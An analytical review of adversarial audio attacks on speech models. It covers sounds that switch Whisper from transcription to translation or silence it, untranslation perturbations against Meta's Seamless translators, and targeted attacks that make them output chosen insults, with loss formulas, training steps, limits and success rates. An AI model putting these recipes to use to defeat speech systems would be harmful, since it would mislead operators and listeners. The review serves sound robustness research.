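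The closest later test is probably in *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026), which attacked four speech models' transcription of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The models included Whisper medium and large-v3-turbo. The attack raised the average word error rate of fine-tuned versions of these models from 16.4% to 92.6%. Newer training has evidently not made Whisper immune to small changes in the audio.

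Nafez and colleagues targeted the words rather than the language token. They also allowed an SNR as low as 27 dB, at which a perturbation's amplitude relative to the speech is about eight times what it is at 45 dB. Their results therefore can't show whether a perturbation as faint as Olivier and Raj's would still change the language that turbo detects.

There also seem to be no published attacks on models that only identify languages, such as the one Radford and colleagues used to label Whisper's training data. Such a model should be a simpler target than Whisper, since its only output is a label.

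Speaker identification is the closest equivalent to language detection, since both choose one answer from a fixed list. In *FoolHD*, Shahin Shamsabadi, Teixeira and colleagues (2020) attacked a model that distinguishes 250 speakers. With white-box access, they made it name a speaker of their choice in 99.2% of cases, and the altered recordings scored highly on a standard measure of perceived speech quality. A separate language detector that covers a hundred languages may well be just as easy to fool, so an operator shouldn't assume it is safer than Whisper's own.

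## How can a short sound make Whisper translate when it is set to transcribe?

Whisper can detect the language from the audio, but in normal use it never infers the task from the audio, so an attacker who wants a translation has no task-detection step to fool. Raina and Gales instead trained a short sound to override the task setting. When they placed it before French speech, Whisper translated nearly all the test recordings into English, even though the decoder prefix still contained the "transcribe" token.

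The method grew out of an earlier attack. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained a 0.64-second sound that makes Whisper produce its end-of-text token immediately, leaving the transcript empty. On English recordings outside the training set, the sound silenced the medium-sized model 97.8% of the time.

To silence Whisper, an attacker needs it to output the same single token for every recording. Each recording has its own translation, so to make Whisper translate, Raina and Gales needed a target text for each one.

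### Training on Whisper's own translations

Raina and Gales got the target texts from Whisper. For each training recording *x*<sub>j</sub>, they ran the model with the "translate" token and kept its output:

$$y_j^{\text{tl}} = \arg\max_y\; P(y \mid x_j, \text{translate})$$

They then put "transcribe" back in the prefix and looked for a single sound δ that makes all these translations as likely as possible when it comes before the recordings:

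$$\hat\delta = \arg\max_\delta \prod_j P(y_j^{\text{tl}} \mid \delta \oplus x_j, \text{transcribe}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

The symbol ⊕ means that one piece of audio follows the other. In the language confusion attack, Olivier and Raj instead added the perturbation to the speech itself.

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, with one term for every token of every translation. This is the loss for gradient descent:

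$$\text{loss}(\delta) = -\sum_j \sum_m \log P(y_{j,m}^{\text{tl}} \mid y_{j,<m}^{\text{tl}},\; \delta \oplus x_j,\; \text{transcribe})$$

For the three-second clip of "Le train part à huit heures", the attacker first runs Whisper with the "translate" token and stores the result, "The train leaves at eight o'clock". Each training iteration then works like this:

1. The program joins the current sound to the front of the clip. A 0.64-second sound has 10,240 samples and the clip has 48,000, so the encoder receives 58,240 samples plus the usual padding.
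2. The program gives the decoder the "transcribe" prefix and the stored translation. It reads off how probable each token of the translation is, given the tokens before it. "The" starts out very improbable, because "Le" is the natural first word of a transcript.
3. It adjusts the sound's 10,240 samples to lower the loss and applies the amplitude limit. The speech itself stays as it was.

The program does this for batches of recordings, since the sound has to work on all of them.

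Because the targets come from Whisper, the attacker needs no human translations, and any collection of French speech will do. Whisper also already assigns these targets a high probability under a different prefix, so the sound only has to bring out an existing ability, which is much easier than creating a new one. But the attack can't make the model perform well on a task it does badly. Raina and Gales left out the versions of Whisper smaller than medium because those models translate too poorly.

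The program enforces the amplitude limit by clamping each sample. If ε is 0.02 and a gradient step moves a sample to 0.031, the program sets it to 0.02. Raina and colleagues chose this limit for the muting sound because it kept the sound's power below that of typical speech.

A sound that comes before the speech suits live audio because the attacker doesn't need to know what the speaker will say or align the sound with the words.

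Raina and Gales don't report how long the training took. Training the muting sound for the same model took 8.4 hours on one data-centre GPU, with 160 passes over about five hours of speech. A task-switching sound would probably take at least as long, because its loss covers a whole sentence instead of one token.

### The set-up

Raina and Gales attacked the medium-sized Whisper, the same size that Olivier and Raj had used. Their recordings came from FLEURS, which has about 12 hours of speech per language and matching sentences across languages. They trained each sound on the training recordings for one language and tested it on that language's test recordings. Each sound is therefore universal only in that it works on unseen recordings in the same language. They didn't test whether a sound trained on French would also work on German speech.

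They trained sounds of three strengths for French:

| Sound | Duration | Amplitude limit | Samples to optimise | Encoder vectors it spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.64 s | 0.02 | 10,240 | 32 |
| Middle | 0.64 s | 0.2 | 10,240 | 32 |
| Strong | 5.12 s | 2.0 | 81,920 | 256 |

A limit of 2.0 is twice the loudest value an ordinary audio file can hold, so it hardly restricts the strong sound, which listeners could easily notice. In the first version of their paper, from July 2024, Raina and Gales gave this sound's duration as 2.56 seconds. The revised version from October gives 5.12 seconds but reports exactly the same scores, so the longer figure is presumably a correction.

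### Results for French

The scores below compare Whisper's output with English reference translations. The first and last rows are the baselines without an attack.

| Task token | Sound | P(en) | BLEU | COMET | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| transcribe | none | 0% | 0.42 | 14.9 | 115% |
| transcribe | weak | 42.9% | 8.63 | 16.5 | 91.5% |
| transcribe | middle | 62.4% | 11.0 | 32.9 | 79.4% |
| transcribe | strong | 98.2% | 17.5 | 47.4 | 57.6% |
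| translate | none | 100% | 17.4 | 51.0 | 55.3% |

Even the weak sound, which is quiet and lasts under two-thirds of a second, raised the average probability of English from 0% to 43%. The middle sound, with an amplitude limit ten times higher, added about 20 percentage points. The strong sound raised the probability to almost 100%, but it is both louder and eight times longer than the middle one, so the results don't establish whether loudness or length mattered more.

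With the strong sound, BLEU was as high as in true translation mode, but the wording of the translations differed. Raina and Gales measured a WER of 21% when they used Whisper's normal translations of the same clips as the reference.

### German, Russian and Korean

Raina and Gales trained strong sounds for three more languages. All of them made Whisper write English, but the translations were worse than usual:

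| Speech | P(en) with attack | BLEU with attack | BLEU, true translate mode | COMET with attack | COMET, true translate mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 98.2% | 17.5 | 17.4 | 47.4 | 51.0 |
| German | 95.5% | 13.0 | 18.9 | 23.8 | 45.0 |
| Russian | 95.4% | 10.4 | 14.6 | 16.8 | 40.6 |
| Korean | 98.1% | 8.46 | 9.68 | 18.4 | 34.9 |

COMET fell by roughly half in these three languages and by only 7% in French. One possible reason is that Raina and Gales developed their method on French and may have chosen an amplitude, duration and training settings that happened to suit it. If so, the results in the other three languages are a better guide to what an attacker would get on the first attempt.

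Many of the errors in the attacked output were extra words. The next table compares that output with Whisper's normal translations of the same clips, in errors per 100 words.

| Speech | Extra words | Missing words | Changed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 6.7 | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| German | 18.9 | 14.3 | 18.3 |
| Russian | 32.7 | 10.7 | 12.5 |
| Korean | 31.7 | 10.9 | 21.5 |

With the attack, 167 of the translations from Russian began with "however, it is clear that", compared with only one without it. Raina and Gales suggest that the sound had come to act like spoken words, which Whisper wrote down before translating the real speech.

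The phrase can't account for all the extra words. The Russian clips average about 19 words, according to Raina and colleagues, so a five-word phrase at the start of every translation would add about 26 extra words per 100, less than the 32.7 in the table. Raina and Gales don't describe the other insertions.

The training procedure may explain why such phrases remain. During training, the decoder always receives the correct earlier words of the translation, regardless of what it would have written itself. As an invented example, suppose the sound gives "However" a probability of 60% as the first word and the correct word 30%. The correct first word then adds −ln 0.3, or about 1.2, to the loss. Because the decoder still receives the correct word before predicting the next one, the mistake doesn't increase the loss on the rest of the sentence. If imitating English words makes each of the 20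 or so later words even slightly more probable, the total loss can still fall. In real use, the decoder isn't given the correct word, so it writes "However" and continues from there.

In *GhostPrefix*, Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026) produced this side effect on purpose. They trained sounds of around one second that make a speech model begin its transcript with "Give me a wrong answer" and then transcribe the real speech as usual. The training target for each recording was that phrase followed by the model's own transcript of the clean audio, much as Raina and Gales had used the model's own translations. On English speech, the phrase appeared at the start of 97.1% of transcripts from the medium-sized Whisper model. This makes Raina and Gales's explanation more credible, since a short sound can evidently work like a spoken phrase across many recordings.

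Alternatively, "however, it is clear that" could be a filler phrase set off by the noise and not learned in training. Whisper tends to produce stock phrases when there is no speech, as in the five seconds of loud noise. Zolkepli collected 40,891 such phrases in 100 languages and found that the usual ones differ from language to language. Playing random noise of the same length and loudness before the Russian clips, with Whisper in true translation mode, would distinguish the two explanations. Raina and Gales report no such control. Raina and colleagues did try random sounds in the muting study and found that they had no effect, but those sounds were short.

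A noise control would also help explain the lower translation quality. Random noise almost certainly wouldn't make Whisper translate 95% of the clips, but it might well cause some of the extra and missing words.

### All or nothing

Raina and Gales found that the average P(en) of 43% came from 43% of the outputs being English and the rest French, not from every output mixing the two languages. The classifier gave almost every output a probability of English near 0% or near 100%.

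They checked this by ranking the outputs by P(en) and computing BLEU for the outputs above and below each possible cut-off. BLEU changed abruptly where 43% of the outputs counted as English for the weak sound, 62% for the middle one and 98% for the strong one. They saw the same pattern in the other three languages and concluded that there are "no partial modes". On this view, each recording either switches completely or stays in transcription mode, and a stronger sound switches more recordings.

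The published averages allow a rough test of that claim. If a share *p* of the outputs are normal translations and the rest are normal transcripts, the average score should be

$$\text{score} = p \times \text{score}_{\text{translate}} + (1-p) \times \text{score}_{\text{transcribe}}$$

For the weak sound, *p* is 0.429, and the expected BLEU is 0.429 × 17.4 + 0.571 × 0.42, or 7.7. The table gives the same calculation for all three sounds and three scores.

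| Sound | BLEU expected | BLEU observed | WER expected | WER observed | COMET expected | COMET observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 7.7 | 8.63 | 89% | 91.5% | 30 | 16.5 |
| Middle | 11.0 | 11.0 | 78% | 79.4% | 37 | 32.9 |
| Strong | 17.1 | 17.5 | 56% | 57.6% | 50 | 47.4 |

BLEU isn't strictly additive, because it pools word matches over the whole test set, but the approximation is good enough here. BLEU and WER are both close to the expected values. These averages can't rule out half-English outputs, since a text that starts in English and switches to French halfway would score about the same. The ranking by P(en) is better evidence against them. If many outputs had been half English, those that the classifier labelled as French would still have matched many words in the English references, and BLEU would not have changed so sharply.

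COMET was lower than expected for all three sounds, so the attack does seem to reduce quality as well as change the language. The shortfall is small for the middle and strong sounds but 14 points for the weak one, which is hard to explain. If the weak sound's French outputs scored the usual 14.9, its English outputs must have averaged only about 19 on COMET, compared with 51 for normal translations. Yet the same calculation gives them a BLEU of almost 20, which is better than normal. The weak sound may instead have damaged the outputs that stayed in French. Its COMET score of 16.5 could also be a mistake, since Raina and Gales write that their COMET curves show the same trends as the BLEU curves.

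The loss of quality is much clearer in the other languages. The same calculation predicts COMET scores of 43 for German, 39 for Russian and 34 for Korean, but the observed scores were 24, 17 and 18. Each output was still almost entirely in English or almost entirely in the source language, but only the French results fit well with Raina and Gales's statement that Whisper behaves as if it were in translation mode when the attack succeeds.

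### Why the language switches completely

The reason may be that Whisper's decoder writes its output one word at a time. Once it has written "The", a French word is unlikely to follow, because the text it learned from rarely changes language mid-sentence. The first word may therefore determine the language of the whole output.

Suppose Whisper scores "Le" 3 points above "The" on one French clip and 6 points above it on another. A weak sound that raises "The" by 4 points relative to "Le" on both clips makes Whisper translate the first. On the second, "Le" still leads by 2 points, so the transcript stays in French. A stronger sound that causes a 7-point shift would make Whisper translate both. Each clip's output therefore changes abruptly, even though the scores shift gradually as the sound gets stronger.

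Liu and colleagues give a similar explanation for why sounds before the speech work so well on models like Whisper. They argue that the opening audio has an unusually large influence on the first few tokens, and that this influence persists because the decoder bases each token on the earlier ones.

Their results support this only in part. After the inserted phrase, the rest of the transcript differed from the normal one by 10% to 21% on the six Whisper models they tested, but by only 1% to 4% on models that don't build on their earlier output. This is consistent with errors spreading from word to word. However, two models from Meta's Omnilingual ASR family also generate text token by token, and their transcripts differed by only 2%, so something else about Whisper must make it more easily disturbed.

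Results from the muting attack also suggest that the first token is decisive. Raina and colleagues measured how much tiny changes in different parts of the audio affect that token's probability. When the attack on the medium-sized model succeeded, the probability was about 24 times as sensitive to the sound as to the speech, but when it failed, the probability was 2.6 times as sensitive to the speech. Nobody appears to have published the same measurement for the task-switching attack.

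Muting, by contrast, could partly succeed. The recordings that the sound failed to silence were long, but the attack still shortened their transcripts from an average of 43 words to 25. This difference between the attacks makes sense if the language is hard to change once a sentence has begun. Whisper can stop after any word, so a muting sound that fails at the first token can still end the transcript early, but a sound that fails to make the first word English is much less likely to make a later one English.

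Olivier and Raj's language confusion attack fits this explanation less well, because it produced outputs that mixed the true language with the target language. Their perturbation covered the whole recording, and the prefix probably contained a language token that contradicted the speech. OpenAI trained Whisper extensively to turn foreign speech into English, but never trained it for that situation. The clean switch may therefore be specific to translation into English.

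### Which control does the sound override?

Raina and Gales describe their attack as overriding the task setting. Their results would look the same if the sound instead changed the decoder's output language. Whisper translates only into English, so translating French speech and writing English for it produce the same text, and P(en) can't distinguish them.

Peng and colleagues had already shown that the wrong language token can make Whisper translate even when the prefix contains "transcribe". A sound that pushes the decoder towards English could also make it translate, without weakening the task token's influence.

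Raina and Gales describe a prefix that contains the token for the language spoken, but they don't say whether their software fixed this token in advance or detected the language from the altered audio. If the software detected it, the sound may have made Whisper label some French clips as English, and the wrong token could then have caused the English output. The training didn't aim for this mislabeling, but could have caused it as a side effect. In *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, editing the encoder's vectors was enough to change the language of Whisper's transcript.

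If the task token was fixed, the sound must have worked through the encoder's vectors alone, either by countering that token or by changing the decoder's output language.

Raina and colleagues trained the muting sound on English speech with the "transcribe" token, then tested it on French, German, Russian and Korean speech with the "translate" token. It still silenced the smallest Whisper model at least 94% of the time, but it silenced the medium-sized model only 10.5% to 51% of the time, depending on the language. In larger models, then, such a sound seems to depend on the tokens it was trained with, rather than override whatever is in the prefix. The change from English to other languages may account for some of the drop, though.

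Two experiments would help to settle the question. The easier one, which needs no new attack, is to run the French clips without any added sound, using the English language token and "transcribe", and compare the results with the attacked outputs. If the attacked outputs resemble these results more than they resemble Whisper's normal translations, the sound probably works by changing the language. The other experiment is to train a sound that makes Whisper write German from English speech, with the English token and "transcribe" in the prefix. OpenAI never trained Whisper to translate out of English, so the sound would have no German translation mode to switch on. If the attack still worked, the sound would have to be acting on the output language.

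Testing a model that can translate into many languages would show more directly whether the sound imitates a "translate" command or pushes the decoder towards English. If the operator has chosen Spanish as the output language, the model should produce Spanish in the first case and English in the second.

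## Can a speech translator be made to leave speech untranslated?

Unlike Whisper, Meta's Seamless models can translate into many languages, and the operator chooses which one. In *When Translators Refuse to Translate*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) computed perturbations that override this choice. When the operator sets Seamless to translate English speech into German, their untranslation attack makes the model transcribe the English instead. With white-box access, the attack worked on more than nine in ten English recordings.

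The attacks targeted two speech translation models, Seamless M4T v2 and Seamless Expressive. Seamless M4T v2 has 2.3 billion parameters and, according to *Seamless* (2023), accepts speech in about 100 languages and produces text in 96. Seamless Expressive covers six languages and is designed to preserve the speaker's rhythm, pauses and vocal style in the translation.

### One token for both language and task

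Where Whisper's decoder prefix has separate language and task tokens, the Seamless prefix has a start token followed by a single token for the language to be written. The operator doesn't have to say which language is being spoken. For the clip of "Le train part à huit heures", the settings compare as follows:

| Output wanted | Whisper's tokens | Seamless's token |
|---|---|---|
| French transcript | French, transcribe | French |
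| English translation | French, translate | English |
| German translation | no official setting | German |

Seamless transcribes speech when the output language is the same as the spoken language. The Seamless Communication Team (2025), in *Joint speech and text machine translation for up to 100 languages*, trained one text decoder on transcription, speech translation and text translation. The same decoder can therefore write either a French transcript or an English translation of a French clip, and a single token determines which it writes.

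### How close the transcript is

Wu and colleagues measured how firmly that token rules out the transcript. They gave M4T v2 English speech with the language token set to English and noted the model's top choice, such as "Hello". They then set the token to French and noted the new top choice, such as "Bonjour". They looked up the scores of both words while the model was translating into French. The last column below converts the mean scores into relative probabilities, as if they all came from one recording.

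| Token, during translation into French | Mean score | Probability relative to the French token |
|---|---|---|
| Top French token | 15.05 | 1 |
| Matching English token | 7.35 | about 1 in 2,200 |
| Average token in the vocabulary | 1.09 | about 1 in 1,150,000 |

The English word almost never appears in normal use. But to make it appear, an attacker has to close a gap of 7.7 points, compared with 14 for a typical token. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in both models, for translation from English into French and German and the reverse.

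Sentences that begin with a name may inflate the English average, because "Tom" is the correct first token in both languages. If a tenth of the sentences began with a name, the English token would average about 6.5 in the rest, still far above 1.09.

Some wrong French words must be even closer than the transcript. For example, "Salut" would probably score higher than "Hello" as a translation of "Hello", but it wouldn't harm the user. The transcript matters to an attacker because it is the nearest output that is useless as a translation.

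Wu and colleagues suggest that the tendency to leave speech untranslated comes from training on several tasks at once, from training texts that keep some foreign words, and from using a token as a prompt. They don't test these explanations separately. The first is plausible because the tasks share a decoder.

### The attack on a single recording

To compute a perturbation, the attacker takes these steps:

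1. The program runs the model on the original recording with the token for the language spoken. It stores the decoder's probabilities for the first five tokens of the transcript.
2. It adds the current perturbation to the recording, sets the language token to the operator's choice, and runs the model again.
3. It compares the new probabilities with the stored ones, adjusts the perturbation to bring them closer, and applies a size limit.
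4. It lets the model write its full output and passes the text to a language classifier. If the classifier recognises the language spoken, the attack has succeeded and the program stops. Otherwise it returns to step 2, up to 500 times by default and 1,000 in the main test.

As in Raina and Gales's attack on Whisper, the model supplies the target text.

The program minimises a sum of four terms:

$$\text{loss}(\delta) = L_s + \gamma L_d + \alpha\,\|\delta\| + \beta\,\|\delta - \delta_0\|$$

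The soft-label loss *L<sub>s</sub>* pulls the output towards the transcript, and the distraction loss *L<sub>d</sub>* weakens the influence of the language token. The other two terms keep the perturbation δ small and close to its starting point δ<sub>0</sub>, a piece of background music with an amplitude of 0.1.

The size limit, ε, applies only to the changes made to the music. Each sample may move at most ε from its original value, and ε is normally 0.01. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 87.5% for a limit of 0.001, but the attack is more audible than that limit suggests because the music itself is up to a hundred times larger. The limit therefore can't be compared with Olivier and Raj's 45 dB, which limited everything they added to the speech. Success rose as ε increased to 0.01 and then levelled off, so the computed changes matter and the music alone is not enough.

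### The soft-label loss

Let *Q<sub>t</sub>* be the stored probabilities for the *t*-th token of the transcript, and *P<sub>t</sub>* the probabilities when the model receives the altered audio and the operator's language token. The soft-label loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, added up over the first *T* tokens:

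$$L_s = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_i P_t(i)\,\log\frac{P_t(i)}{Q_t(i)}$$

The inner sum runs over every token *i* in the vocabulary. Earlier attacks mostly used a hard-label loss, −log *P*(correct token), which depends only on the probability of the token the attacker wants. The table compares the two losses for the first word of the French clip when the operator has asked for English, using invented numbers and a three-word vocabulary.

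| First token | Target: transcript of the original clip | Output before the attack | Output after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le | 90% | 2% | 85% |
| Les | 8% | 1% | 10% |
| The | 2% | 97% | 5% |
| **Soft-label loss** | 0 | 3.7 | 0.02 |
| **Hard-label loss for "Le"** | 0.11 | 3.9 | 0.16 |

Both losses fall as "Le" overtakes "The". The soft-label loss reaches zero once the output matches the model's ordinary transcription, including its slight uncertainty between "Le" and "Les". The hard-label loss is still 0.11 at that point and keeps pushing the probability of "Le" towards 100%. Wu and colleagues found the hard-label loss harder to optimise and suspect this is because the model rarely assigns such high probabilities.

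The formula weights each token by *P*, so the loss is largest when the attacked model favours a token that the transcript makes very unlikely. At the start, nearly all of the 3.7 loss comes from "The". This is useful because the attack is mainly meant to get rid of the translation.

### How a few words carry the sentence

The program targets only the first five tokens, which saves computation and keeps the loss simple. The model usually produces the remaining words anyway. For example, Wu and colleagues targeted only the tokens of "With great power" in "With great power comes great responsibility", and the model wrote the entire sentence in English instead of French.

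Their explanation, which the Whisper results also suggested, is that the decoder tends to stay in the language of its first words. A test with different values of *T* supports this. Even when the loss covered only the first token, the attack succeeded on 88.5% of recordings on average. Longer targets helped at first, but beyond a certain length the success rate levelled off or fell. Five tokens worked best on Common Voice.

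The 88.5% probably overstates how often changing the first word is enough to change the rest. The program searches until the classifier accepts the whole output, so it may pass over many perturbations that changed only the first word before it finds one that changed the whole output. The perturbation also covers the full recording, so it may alter the encoder's vectors in ways that make English more likely later in the sentence. A cleaner test would leave the audio unchanged, force the decoder to start with the transcript's first word, and count how often the model continues in that language.

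Some failed attacks also show this mechanism. M4T v2 normally translates "Tom and Jerry is an animated comedy series" into French as "Tom et Jerry est une série comique d'animation". Under attack, it wrote "Tom and Jerry est une série comique d'animation". The attack changed the words it targeted, but French text often contains English names and titles, so an opening like this is weak evidence that an English sentence will follow. The language token still specified French, and the model went back to French right after the title. Wu and colleagues found that this kind of failure was more common when speech began with a proper noun.

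Seamless can therefore stop partway between the two tasks, whereas Raina and Gales saw no partial switches in Whisper. The difference may arise because they trained their attack sounds on whole translations, not just the opening tokens.

### The distraction loss

Wu and colleagues designed the second loss for sentences like the one about Tom and Jerry. At each step, the decoder's self-attention gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A token with a larger weight contributes more to the next calculation. In the paper's illustration, the start token gets 0.6, the language token 0.15, and two words of output 0.09 and 0.16. Each layer has several sets of such weights, called heads. If *w<sub>h,t</sub>* is the weight of the language token in head *h* at step *t*, then

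$$L_d = -\sum_t \sum_h \log(1 - w_{h,t})$$

A weight of 0.15 on the language token adds 0.16 to the loss, and a weight of 0.6 adds 0.92. Reducing the loss means finding audio that makes the decoder rely less on that token.

The program applies this loss in the decoder's second block, the first block where the audio can affect the self-attention weights. Each block applies self-attention to the tokens before bringing in the encoder's vectors, so the self-attention weights in the first block depend only on the tokens.

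Wu and colleagues describe the effect as making the model forget the target language. That seems too strong, because the first block has already mixed information from the language token into the vectors for later positions, and later blocks can still attend to the token directly.

The two losses also help only modestly. In a comparison on 500 recordings from each collection, the average success rate was 90.8% without them and 93.5% with both, which means they removed about 30% of the failures. Each loss also helped on its own. Wu and colleagues don't report whether the distraction loss helped most with sentences that begin with names, which would be the best check of the reasoning behind it. Most of the attack's success evidently comes from choosing the transcript as the target, since the attack already produced the transcript about nine times out of ten with a simpler loss.

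### Success on different recordings and languages

For the main test, Wu and colleagues took 200 English recordings from each of six datasets and set the models to translate into German. They counted an attack as successful only if the output was in English, and treated partly translated output as a failure.

| Recordings | Success, M4T v2 | Success, Expressive |
|---|---|---|
| Common Voice (volunteers reading aloud) | 86% | 95.5% |
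| TIMIT (sentences read in a controlled setting) | 89% | 89% |
| Europarl-ST (European Parliament speeches) | 100% | 99.5% |
| MuST-C (TED talks) | 90.5% | 97% |
| LibriSpeech, clean (audiobooks) | 98.5% | 96% |
| LibriSpeech, other (audiobooks) | 96% | 97.5% |
| **Average** | **93.3%** | **95.8%** |

With 200 recordings in each set, differences of three or four points could be chance. Wu and colleagues looked into the lower figures on Common Voice and TIMIT and found that the model's own transcripts were often inaccurate and its confidence in them was low, which makes them poor targets for the attacker.

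The attack took about a minute per recording on Seamless Expressive, using a consumer graphics card.

The attack lowered M4T v2's BLEU score on MuST-C, which comes with German reference translations, from 24.2 to 5.1, and Seamless Expressive's from 39.2 to 5.4. About 2 of M4T v2's remaining points could come from the 9.5% of recordings on which the attack failed, if the model translated those normally. Names and numbers that look the same in English and German could account for some of the rest.

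Neither the success rate nor BLEU measures how accurate the untranslated text was. Wu and colleagues give no word error rate for the English output, although their examples are correct transcripts. The language classifier's output also determines when the attack stops, so a classification error in the attacker's favour ends the search and seems to count as a success. This matters most for short outputs, where the classifier has little text to analyse.

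They also tested M4T v2 on every pairing of four languages, again with 200 recordings for each:

| Language spoken | Set to English | Set to French | Set to German | Set to Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 85% | 86% | 85% |
| French | 82% | – | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| German | 78% | 79% | – | 82.5% |
| Spanish | 72.5% | 73.5% | 75% | – |

The average is 81%. The attack also made M4T v2 write French, German and Spanish when the language token was English, so it doesn't simply push the model towards English.

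Success depended more on the language spoken than on the language requested. It averaged 85% for English speech and 74% for Spanish, but for any one spoken language it varied by less than five points across the requested languages. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower figures for Spanish to weaker speech recognition, but they give no error rates. The training data don't obviously support this explanation, because *Seamless* places all four languages in its best-resourced group, with over 1,000 hours each.

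Translation into English was the hardest to prevent for all three other languages. The margins are only 1 to 3.5 points, so this may be due to chance.

### A sound that works after any sentence

Wu and colleagues looked for a universal perturbation to attack live speech. They first tried adding one fixed sound on top of the speech, as Olivier and Raj had done to confuse Whisper's language detection, but every attempt failed. They attribute the failures to the variety of speech and the robustness of current models. The Seamless Communication Team reports that its system is about 50% more resilient to background noise and speaker variation than earlier systems.

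They then placed the sound after the speech, and this worked. In the notation used for Raina and Gales's attack, the attacker looks for

$$\hat\delta = \arg\min_\delta \sum_j \left[ L_s(x_j \oplus \delta) + \gamma L_d(x_j \oplus \delta) + \alpha\|\delta\| \right]$$

A sound added over speech overlaps with different vowels and consonants in every recording, so its effect on the encoder's vectors varies. An appended sound doesn't overlap with the speech, which probably makes its effect more consistent.

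A sound at the end of a recording can change the first word of the output because Seamless, like Whisper, encodes the whole recording before decoding begins. In the older recurrent models that Wu and colleagues cite, a sound could affect only the moment when it occurred and what came after.

The attack may also be less effective against a streaming translator, which starts to write while the person is still talking. A later sound can't change words that the user has already received. Meta built one such system, SeamlessStreaming, on M4T v2, but Wu and colleagues didn't test it.

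The standard sound lasts one second and starts as random noise with an amplitude of 0.1. Training can then change each sample by up to 0.3, a much looser limit than the one for single recordings. Wu and colleagues trained the sound on each of four collections of English speech and then on all four together, keeping a tenth of the recordings for testing. In the table below, rows show the training data and columns show the test data.

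| Trained on | Recordings | Common Voice 16.1 | Common Voice 17.0 | TIMIT | MuST-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice 16.1 | 3,408 | 71.2% | 70.4% | 77% | 73.4% |
| Common Voice 17.0 | 1,877 | 75.4% | 77.4% | 70.2% | 73.6% |
| TIMIT | 1,680 | 15% | 15% | 77.8% | 69.2% |
| MuST-C | 1,574 | 6.4% | 4.6% | 12.8% | 79.4% |
| All four | 8,539 | 75.8% | 73.4% | 89.6% | 77.8% |

Every sound worked on at least 71% of new recordings from the collection it was trained on. The sounds trained on Common Voice also worked on the other collections, but the one trained on MuST-C worked almost nowhere else.

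Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because Common Voice is more varied. Volunteers record it at home on all sorts of equipment, while TIMIT and MuST-C are fairly clean. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, since Common Voice 17.0 has only slightly more recordings than TIMIT or MuST-C, and the larger Common Voice collection gave no clear advantage over the smaller one. Variety fits most of the table, but it doesn't explain why the sound trained on TIMIT worked on 69% of MuST-C recordings while the one trained on MuST-C worked on only 13% of TIMIT's. Training on all four collections gave a success rate of at least 73% everywhere, so an attacker doesn't need to know the reason.

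Duration had a sharp effect at the short end. Wu and colleagues trained sounds of five lengths on Common Voice 17.0 and tested them on version 16.1:

| Duration | 0.5 s | 0.75 s | 1 s | 1.25 s | 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.1% | 63.4% | 76.5% | 78.2% | 79.3% |

The sound was about as reliable after 4 words of speech as after 32. It was less reliable after sentences of one to three words, which were rare in the training data.

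Training the sound is slow but practical. One pass over the Common Voice 17.0 recordings took about 45 minutes, so the standard 30 passes would take nearly a day. In the instructions for their code, Wu and colleagues allow 36 hours on one graphics card for the whole universal experiment. The finished sound can then be reused without further training, and it worked on some attempts even when played through a loudspeaker in a meeting room.

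As with Raina and Gales's sound, the universal sound may cause the model to write whatever language it hears or simply to write English, since all four collections contain English speech. Playing the sound after French speech with the language token set to German would distinguish these explanations. A French transcript would mean that the sound stops translation in general, and an English translation would mean that it has the same effect as changing the token to English. Wu and colleagues report no such test.

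### Attacks on the meaning of a translation

An attacker could also make the translation wrong without changing the output language. Wu and colleagues tried this first, on 500 French and 500 German recordings that M4T v2 was translating into English. They adapted a well-known attack on speech recognition so that it changed the audio until the first token of the translation was different.

The translations changed, but most still meant roughly the same. For example, "Does your arm hurt you?" became "Is your arm hurting?" The new translations' average similarity in meaning to the old ones, on a scale where 1 is identical, was 0.70 for French and 0.71 for German. A few were badly wrong, such as "on this occasion, and then the cavalry" for a sentence about a man being made a knight.

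Wu and colleagues checked translations from French by hand and judged that 28% had lost key information. The untranslation attack succeeded on 85%, though it took 2.7 minutes per recording instead of 0.7.

This comparison favours the untranslation attack in two ways. The rival attack stopped as soon as one token changed, while the untranslation attack continued until the whole output was in the wrong language. The rival attack was also limited to a total amplitude of 0.01, while the untranslation attack started from music at 0.1. The 28% is therefore better read as the result of a weak attack than as a measure of how well Seamless protects meaning.

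Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on the untranslation attack, had much more success with a stronger attack in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*. They made Seamless output insults such as "Are you insane?" whatever the speaker had said. They used a hard-label loss on every token of the chosen phrase and kept the perturbation between 1 and 4 kHz to make it less noticeable. Each test covered 12 recordings and five phrases, for 60 attempts. They counted an attempt as successful if the output was close enough in meaning to the phrase.

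| Limit on the perturbation | Success, M4T v2 | Success, Expressive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57 of 60 | 55 of 60 |
| 0.1 | 54 of 60 | 49 of 60 |
| 0.01 | 25 of 60 | 36 of 60 |

The limit here applies to the whole perturbation, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for untranslation. They show that an attacker can force a chosen meaning, but that this is much harder when the perturbation has to be faint.

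Liu, Wu and colleagues found that the attack's success depended mainly on the language of the translation and hardly at all on the language spoken. The untranslation results showed the opposite. The two findings are consistent if success depends on the language the attacker wants the model to write, which is the operator's chosen language for a false translation and the spoken language for an untranslated sentence.

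Their perturbations also carried over between output languages. On Seamless Large, an earlier model in the family, perturbations computed only for English output produced the intended meaning in Spanish in 22 of 60 attempts. When they computed the perturbations for English, Mandarin, German and French together, this rose to 55 of 60, although Spanish was not among the targets. These perturbations seem to change something like the content of the speech, which the decoder then expresses in whichever language the token specifies, whereas the untranslation attack keeps the content and changes the language.

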